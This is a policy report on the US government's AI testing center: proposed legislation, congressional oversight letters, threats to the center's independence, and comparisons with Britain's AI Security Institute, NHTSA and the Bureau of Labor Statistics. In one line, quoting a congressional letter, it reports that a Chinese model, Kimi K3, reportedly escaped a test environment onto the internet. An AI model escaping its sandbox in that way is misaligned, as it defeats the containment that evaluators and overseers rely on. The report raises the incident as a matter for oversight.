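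This made the draft harder to pass. It would have overridden some state AI laws, and the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers did not expect the House to pass it, partly because some companies opposed it.

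Obernolte presented the Great American AI Act as a draft for feedback before formal introduction (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). There is no sign that he and Trahan introduced the whole package. Parts of it moved separately. A stand-alone House bill on audits and transparency reports followed in July (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

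The part about the center advanced furthest. Obernolte introduced it on June 18 as the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), with three other Republicans and one Democrat. A week later the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*. The members added work on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on AI systems that do AI research.

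The bill would let the center make voluntary testing agreements for both classified and unclassified evaluations, but would give it no regulatory power. The center's new name would be the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the old initials. The House Science Committee seems to have worked fast. Its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated three days before the vote, refers to an Under Secretary for "Standards and Innovation", a post that does not exist.

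Both parties thought the bill's $20 million a year was too little. Obernolte called it "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, Roll Call reported. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 on technical experts hired under special rules that would let Commerce pay them as much as the Vice President. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the center should perhaps get even more than the amendments proposed. Even if the bill had authorized $100 million, Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

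As of early December, the full House does not appear to have voted on the bill. It and the other bills will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027. Congressional leaders could still attach it to a larger bill, such as the annual defense authorization. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which H.R. 9363 would amend, became law that way.

### What the bills would have prevented

The bills came too late to stop some of the year's changes. H.R. 9363, for example, was introduced after the reported pause on public assessments. Even if one of the bills had been law in January, it would have prevented little.

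The center's third name is the clearest example, although the renaming was one of the least important changes of the year. Executive Order 14434 left existing laws unchanged, so the center would have kept its previous name if Congress had set that name in law.

None of the bills would have protected Burns or Fall. Under H.R. 9363 and the Great American AI Act, the Secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. Both set a three-month deadline for appointing the first director but none for filling later vacancies, so Commerce could have left the post empty just as long.

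The bills would not have guaranteed public reports either. Under H.R. 9363, the director "may" publish an evaluation, following NIST's review procedures as far as the director finds practicable. Publication would have been the director's decision, with no formal role for Cairncross, but a director whom Lutnick could dismiss would probably have gone along with a pause. The Great American AI Act requires publication only of summaries of the private audits, and the director could redact those summaries. H.R. 9363 would have been more useful to Congress itself, because it would have required Commerce to send two committees an annual report comparing American AI with that of foreign adversaries.

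The two House proposals might have helped the center most in the fight over testing work. Both would require the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy. Under such a rule, Fall could have attended the meetings that shaped the June order and its testing framework, though he would have had no veto. H.R. 9363 would also have required the center to publish a definition of the AI systems that matter for national or economic security. The NSA's threshold for covered models would have remained in place, so the government could have ended up with two definitions.

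Neither proposal would have stopped the White House from working directly with the center's staff. Both would have let the director send assessments straight to OSTP and the National Security Council. This differs from the reported arrangement because the director would have decided when to send them. Placing the center in NIST by law would have made it harder to move the whole office, but Commerce could still have lent three officials to the White House.

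The Senate bill would have set the strictest limits on access to information that companies gave the center in confidence. Only the center and the company concerned could have seen it. White House aides could have asked for the center's conclusions but not for the information itself, and an official who transferred to the White House would probably have lost access to it. The rule would also have kept the information from the NSA, which could have made joint testing difficult.

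### The letters

Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26, less than three weeks after the Journal reported the pause. Lutnick, who was formally in charge of the center, only got a copy of the letter, as did Bessent, Susie Wiles, and the heads of the Department of Homeland Security and the NSA. Budd evidently thought the White House was making the decisions.

Budd's letter asked that the center continue its work alongside other agencies and that the administration let it publish research where possible. He set no deadline. The center published its GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks later. The letter may have helped, but there is no evidence that it did. It also shows that Congress began asking about the missing reports slightly before August, the date the Associated Press gave for its first questions.

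The August date probably refers to Ro Khanna, the California Democrat, who wrote to Lutnick on August 13. His letter, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats published, asked for answers to four questions by September 1:

- What were the specific reasons for reportedly forcing out Burns and Fall, removing documents about the testing agreements, and blocking the center's assessments?
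- How did Commerce respond to the security problems with Kimi K3, which had reportedly escaped from a test environment onto the internet, and how would it prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models?
- How would Commerce measure and reduce the risks from Chinese open-weight models while the center had no permanent director?
- Would the center test future Chinese models for disinformation, propaganda and censorship?

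Commerce could have answered the last question with a yes or no, which would have shown whether the center had dropped this work or just stopped publishing it.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST, wrote to Lutnick on October 16 that Commerce had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years or produced "a single responsive document". She gave the department until November 6. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) does not list the requests, so it is unclear whether any of them concerned the center. But if Commerce ignored Lofgren's requests, the missing answer to Khanna was probably not a special case.

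### Why Commerce did not have to answer

A letter from one member of Congress is only a request. To compel an answer, a committee has to issue a subpoena, a legal order for documents or testimony. A committee can vote to issue one or let its chair do so, and the majority party controls both the votes and the chair. In 2017 the Justice Department advised that individual members, including the senior minority member of a committee, have no oversight authority unless their chamber or committee grants it.

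Budd belonged to the majority party, but his letter had no more legal force than Khanna's. A senator has more ways to apply pressure, such as delaying a nominee. Babin's committee could have sought a subpoena but does not appear to have done so, even though he wanted the center to have much more money. He may have thought a public fight with the White House would endanger the bill.

Lofgren and Khanna could also ask the Government Accountability Office to investigate the center's staffing and spending, for example, since the office gives requests from senior minority members the same priority as those from committee chairs. Neither seems to have announced such a request.

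### After the November elections

Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees NIST, is a sponsor of the Future of AI Innovation Act. As chair, she could schedule hearings on the center and a vote on the bill.

Lofgren would be the obvious choice to chair the House Science Committee under a Democratic majority. On November 12, nine days after the election, she sent letters about preserving records to more than 30 companies, individuals and federal agencies. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026) quotes a warning to the private recipients that failure to comply could count as obstructing Congress. She appears to be preparing for a time when she could issue subpoenas.

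Her letters to agencies rely on the Federal Records Act, which covers government business on personal devices and encrypted messaging apps. If White House aides gave the center's staff informal instructions, messages on those devices and apps may be the only written evidence. A committee could also subpoena any written version of the June pause, Lutnick's invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross, and the paperwork for lending staff to the White House.

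The administration could still resist a subpoena. The Justice Department, which answers to the President, decides whether to prosecute officials who defy one, and a civil lawsuit to enforce it can take years. The White House could also claim executive privilege, the President's power to keep some internal advice confidential. Commerce officials would therefore be easier to question than White House aides, though Kratsios has testified to the House once this year.

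Congress would find it harder to pass a new law than to get documents, because Trump could veto the law. It may have a better chance of attaching conditions to the center's next appropriation, since Trump would have to veto the whole funding bill to block them.

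## How independent the center was and is

Before 2026 the center had some protection from both its political superiors and the companies whose products it tested, but almost none of that protection was written into law. The 2026 changes weakened its independence from politicians more than from companies.

### Protection from politicians

No law gave the center's director a fixed term or its staff a right to publish. The staff relied for their independence mainly on custom and on NIST's reputation for neutral measurement. That reputation is useful to any Secretary of Commerce, because people trust a NIST measurement more if they believe no politician chose the result. Career scientists would also notice a falsified result, and some might resign over it.

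This happened once before, in 1953, when NIST was called the National Bureau of Standards. The bureau had found that a battery additive called AD-X2 was useless, and the manufacturer complained. Sinclair Weeks, the Secretary of Commerce, thought the bureau had ignored the judgment of the market, and he forced its director, Allen Astin, to resign. Hundreds of the bureau's scientists threatened to leave. Weeks let Astin stay, and a National Academy of Sciences committee later confirmed the tests. Astin had no legal protection, but outsiders could check the bureau's finding, and Weeks needed to keep the staff.

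The center's staff would also be hard to replace. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people consider the center's technical talent some of the strongest in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. But the center's testers would find it harder to repeat what Astin's colleagues did, because outsiders cannot defend reports they have not seen.

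### Protection from the companies

The center's money comes from the government, not from testing fees. Federal ethics law generally bars its employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, so a tester with a large stake in OpenAI could not normally evaluate the company's models.

The main weakness in the center's independence is that it relies on developers for access to unreleased models. Any of the five developers with testing agreements could stop sharing its models if it disliked how the center treated it. The testers already know this, so a developer would not have to make the threat. Tech Policy Press, a publication on technology and democracy, pointed out that the center describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government rather than as an independent evaluator.

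It is hard to tell whether this dependence has ever softened a result. Since 2025 the center has published mostly on Chinese models, whose makers have no agreement to withdraw from. There is some evidence that the center finds embarrassing problems in American products. In September 2025, OpenAI credited it with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites for customers. But OpenAI had already fixed the flaws when it chose to publish the news.

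The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic may have strengthened the testers' position, but only because companies feared Lutnick and the White House.

### The critics' argument

The critics in the Associated Press story on ABC News worry that officials could alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Closer White House direction makes it easier to alter or mute findings.
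2. The administration favors the industry.
3. The center's findings will therefore become less reliable.

White House direction makes it easier to mute the center, although Lutnick could always have blocked a report himself. It lets the White House avoid going through Commerce officials who might object.

The formal chain of command has also failed at the Commerce Department before. In September 2019, Trump wrongly said that Hurricane Dorian was likely to hit Alabama. The local office of the National Weather Service, which is part of the department, corrected him. Five days later, the weather service's parent agency issued an unsigned statement disavowing the correction. The department's inspector general found that the White House had pressed for a statement and that the Secretary's staff had passed the pressure on.

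There is good evidence that the administration favors the industry, but not every company in it. Gizmodo wrote in June that the administration had largely given the industry what it wanted. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not explained how it would check that they complied. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let industry leaders set up their own organization for safety and security standards. However, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and the company also faced export controls. An administration with favorites might want to soften a finding about one company and exaggerate a finding about another, which would harm the center's reliability just as much.

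The conclusion also assumes that officials would use their opportunity and not get caught. Suppressing a finding has a different effect from altering it. If the center tested ten models and officials let it publish only the four reports that make American companies look good, every published number would be correct, but readers would get the wrong impression of the field.

Caroline Siegel Singh, an AI program manager at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the hope was to "put in nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts to enact policy". Siegel Singh did not accuse anyone of changing results. The center measures models and does not enact policy, but the remark is relevant to the dispute over who should run it.

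### Whether anyone altered a finding

The reported pause in June and the lack of new assessments after July suggest that the center's findings may have been withheld. There is no public evidence that anyone altered them.

The GLM-5.2 assessment, published five weeks after news of the pause, gives some reason to think the testers were still free to report what they found. It includes results that an official who wanted to make American companies look good might have cut, such as the Chinese model's resistance to known hijacking attacks. Falsifying the scores would also have been risky, since other laboratories could repeat many of the tests.

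Politicians can also put their own interpretation on a report without changing it. When the center published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Lutnick used the announcement to declare that American AI dominates.

Much less is known about the unpublished findings, which go only to officials and developers. A developer would probably object if the center exaggerated the dangers of its model, but would have little reason to complain if someone played them down. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some of the same models and might notice a discrepancy. Otherwise, an altered internal report could go undetected for years, so the lack of evidence of tampering is not very reassuring.

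### The case for moving closer to the White House

Transformer reports that in June the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before export controls took it offline, and that Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. The testers may have been quite independent at that point, but their evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision to impose the controls. That decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the President.

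Moving the center's leaders closer to those people could help. The White House official Reuters cited in October made this argument, and some people quoted in the Associated Press story thought being closer to Trump might raise the center's profile and perhaps bring it more money. It could also speed up decisions. If a model proved unexpectedly good at attacking power grids, a tester with direct access to the National Cyber Director could report it the same day.

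The argument about money is plausible but unproven. Transformer reports that the center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects at federal agencies. With the $10 million from Congress, the center has about $15 million this year. The loan shows that the executive branch can find extra money for the center, but nobody has linked it to White House involvement, and no further increase seems to have followed.

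There is also a democratic argument for letting the President direct the center, since voters elect a President to run the executive branch. If the center answered to no elected official, its staff could set their own agenda and might drift toward the views of the companies where many of them used to work. By this reasoning, a President worried about cyberattacks should be able to tell the center to test AI models' hacking abilities first.

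This is a good argument for letting politicians choose what the center tests, but not for letting them choose the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* cites a panel of experts on government laboratories who similarly thought the best sponsors set the research goals and let the laboratory decide how to reach them. The June pause concerned only publication, not goals or methods.

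### What OpenAI wants

OpenAI published its own plan for the center on June 2, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) pointed out that the company wanted civilian scientists at the center to oversee frontier safety, while Trump gave the NSA the main role in judging the risks.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to make the center permanent and fund it properly. The director would report to the Secretary of Commerce or another Cabinet-level official, bypassing the head of NIST. The White House would coordinate staff and resources from across the government. Other agencies would lend experts and data on cyber, biological and nuclear risks, and the center would have access to classified computers.

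Once the center had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to be evaluated there before release. The center could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

This would make the center much less dependent on the companies, because they could no longer refuse a test. It would do less to protect the director from politicians, though a report that the developer must publish is harder for the White House to stop.

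OpenAI would benefit from parts of this plan. It also wants the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks, and companies can more easily accept a test that cannot stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned that the mandatory test would have force only if the center could keep up with every new release, and that the center would develop some of its measurements with the companies it measures. OpenAI also wants private organizations, certified by the center, to regularly assess developers. The institute replied that with only about five frontier developers, the government could do this itself, perhaps faster and more independently.

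The same critique describes a plan that Anthropic published eight days after OpenAI's. It would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. So two of the companies whose models the center tests have asked for stronger government testing, which counts against the view that the industry wants the center kept quiet.

### What outside analysts propose

Most outside analysts want Congress to make the center permanent. Brookings, a think tank, recommended this along with well-paid, nonpartisan technical staff. *National security think tank advocates for legislation to support research* (Beard, 2025) quotes the Center for a New American Security as saying that authorizing the testing center and giving it stable funding would "cement its credibility". City Journal, published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, also called for the center to have more capacity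 in *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026). Kratsios himself told a House panel that he supported writing the center into law, according to MeriTalk.

Transformer argues that this would help protect the center from political influence, but without a duty to publish, it would mainly make the center harder to abolish.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes bringing the center closer to the White House while adding safeguards. Its author, a policy fellow, calls for a much larger center that would cost $67–155 million a year to run. By law, the director would be the President's principal adviser on AI risks and have a direct line to the National Security Advisor. The center would report to Congress every year, the Government Accountability Office would review its effectiveness after three years, and the National Academies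 would study the quality of its science.

This would bring the center close to the White House in a different way from the reported arrangement. The director would have a legal right to take warnings to the President, whereas the informal reporting line lets White House aides make requests of the staff. The outside reviewers could also compare what the center found with what it reported.

The think tank proposes a national AI laboratory that Commerce would pay an outside organization to run, as NASA does with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The laboratory's scientists would not be federal employees, so it could pay them more and hire them faster. The think tank also presents freedom to publish as a way to attract them. CAISSI would remain in NIST and help oversee the laboratory.

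Lutnick could not dismiss the laboratory's staff as easily as he can dismiss the center's director, but Commerce would still control the contract and the money. The proposal mentions complaints of micromanagement at laboratories that the Energy Department funds in this way. Recent laboratories of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up, which is a long time in AI.

Some members of Congress have discussed moving the center from the Department of Commerce to the Department of Energy, State or War, according to Transformer. They worry that Commerce's job of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. A move might reduce the pressure on the center to help American companies sell their products, but it would still be under a Secretary who answers to the President.

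Other analysts have focused on whether findings are published. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, lists sharing findings as one of the center's main jobs, although the center's published duties do not clearly require it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticized the secrecy of the White House's testing framework, arguing that a testing system loses credibility and escapes outside scrutiny if nobody publishes the results. Cato usually opposes regulation, so this criticism does not come only from people who want more regulation.

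### How three other bodies compare

Britain's AI Security Institute does nearly the same job as the center. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests cars, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures employment and prices. Each of the three is part of a government department.

| | CAISSI | AI Security Institute | NHTSA | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created by statute? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
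| Head | Chosen by Commerce; no fixed term | Chosen within the government; no statutory term | Confirmed by the Senate; no fixed term | Confirmed by the Senate; four-year term, but the President can end it early |
| Access | Developers' consent for unreleased models | Developers' consent for unreleased models | Buys cars and can demand company records | Mostly voluntary surveys |
| Publication | No clear duty | No statutory duty | Law requires crash-safety information for the public | Release dates fixed in advance |
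| Power over companies | None | None | Sets standards and can order recalls | None |

#### The AI Security Institute

The British institute has little more legal protection than the center, and its leaders are close to the government. According to Transformer, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Yet the institute seems to have more influence than the center, and it has more than three times the staff. Closeness to political leaders can therefore work well if those leaders want the testing to succeed and are willing to publish the results.

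Some of the British institute's findings also appear in developers' reports, which the government does not control. Transformer found that the reports OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by the center. The institute may have found more because it has more staff and money. But when developers publish findings, the public can learn about them even if a government wants to keep quiet.

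#### NHTSA

NHTSA depends much less on the companies whose cars it tests than the center does on AI developers. It can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without asking the manufacturer. The center can test open-weight models without asking the developer, but not unreleased closed models. Federal law also requires the Transportation Department to tell the public how well cars protect people in crashes, and new cars carry the government's safety ratings on their window stickers.

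This duty does not cover everything the agency learns. By 2003 NHTSA's researchers had gathered hundreds of pages of material on the dangers of using a phone while driving. The agency withheld it, partly to avoid angering members of Congress. Two consumer groups sued under the Freedom of Information Act and published the documents in 2009. The same law applies to the center, but it exempts trade secrets, classified information and some internal discussions. Six years would also be far too long to wait for an AI assessment.

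#### The Bureau of Labor Statistics

The bureau has the strongest rules on publication. Under a 1985 directive from the White House budget office, agencies that produce major economic statistics announce release dates in advance, and other officials are supposed to wait until after the release to comment. Career staff finish the monthly jobs figures before the commissioner sees them. A 2018 law also requires statistical agencies to produce objective figures.

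These rules faced a severe test in 2025. On August 1 the bureau reported weak job growth and cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, claiming without evidence that she had rigged the figures. Her four-year term had not protected her, but the bureau still published its next report on schedule in September, and that report also showed weak job growth.

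Like the center, the bureau relies on voluntary cooperation. But its monthly survey of employers covers about 120,000 businesses and government agencies, so a single refusal can't do much damage. If one of the center's five developers withdrew, the government could lose early access to some of the world's best models.

### Which safeguards would have helped

A fixed term would probably not have saved Burns or Fall, since McEntarfer was fired despite having one. Senators would at least have had a chance to raise Burns's years at Anthropic before he started if the job had required Senate confirmation. He might never have got the job, but the center would have avoided losing a director after four days. Mandatory access to models would have made the center more independent of the companies, but it would not have stopped the White House from pausing the center's reports.

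A publication rule would have made the most difference. It would have required the center to publish each assessment of an open-weight model within 30 days of finishing it, unless the Secretary signed a public statement explaining why this would endanger national security. The center could easily have met that deadline with GLM-5.2, which took nine days. In June, Lutnick would have had to sign such a statement for each report he wanted to withhold. Instead, reporters learned about the pause from unnamed officials. The rule would also have made it easier to tell whether assessments stopped appearing after July because someone withheld them or because the center had not finished any.

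Closed models would need a different rule, because their developers have legitimate secrets and need time to fix flaws. OpenAI's proposal that developers publish the findings would cover some of these models, but someone would have to check that the companies did not omit embarrassing findings. The center could do so by publishing its own summary after a model's release.

Lutnick could introduce a publication rule for the center without waiting for Congress, as the White House budget office did for economic statistics. He or a later Secretary could also repeal it, but would have to do so openly if the rule and any changes to it had to be public.
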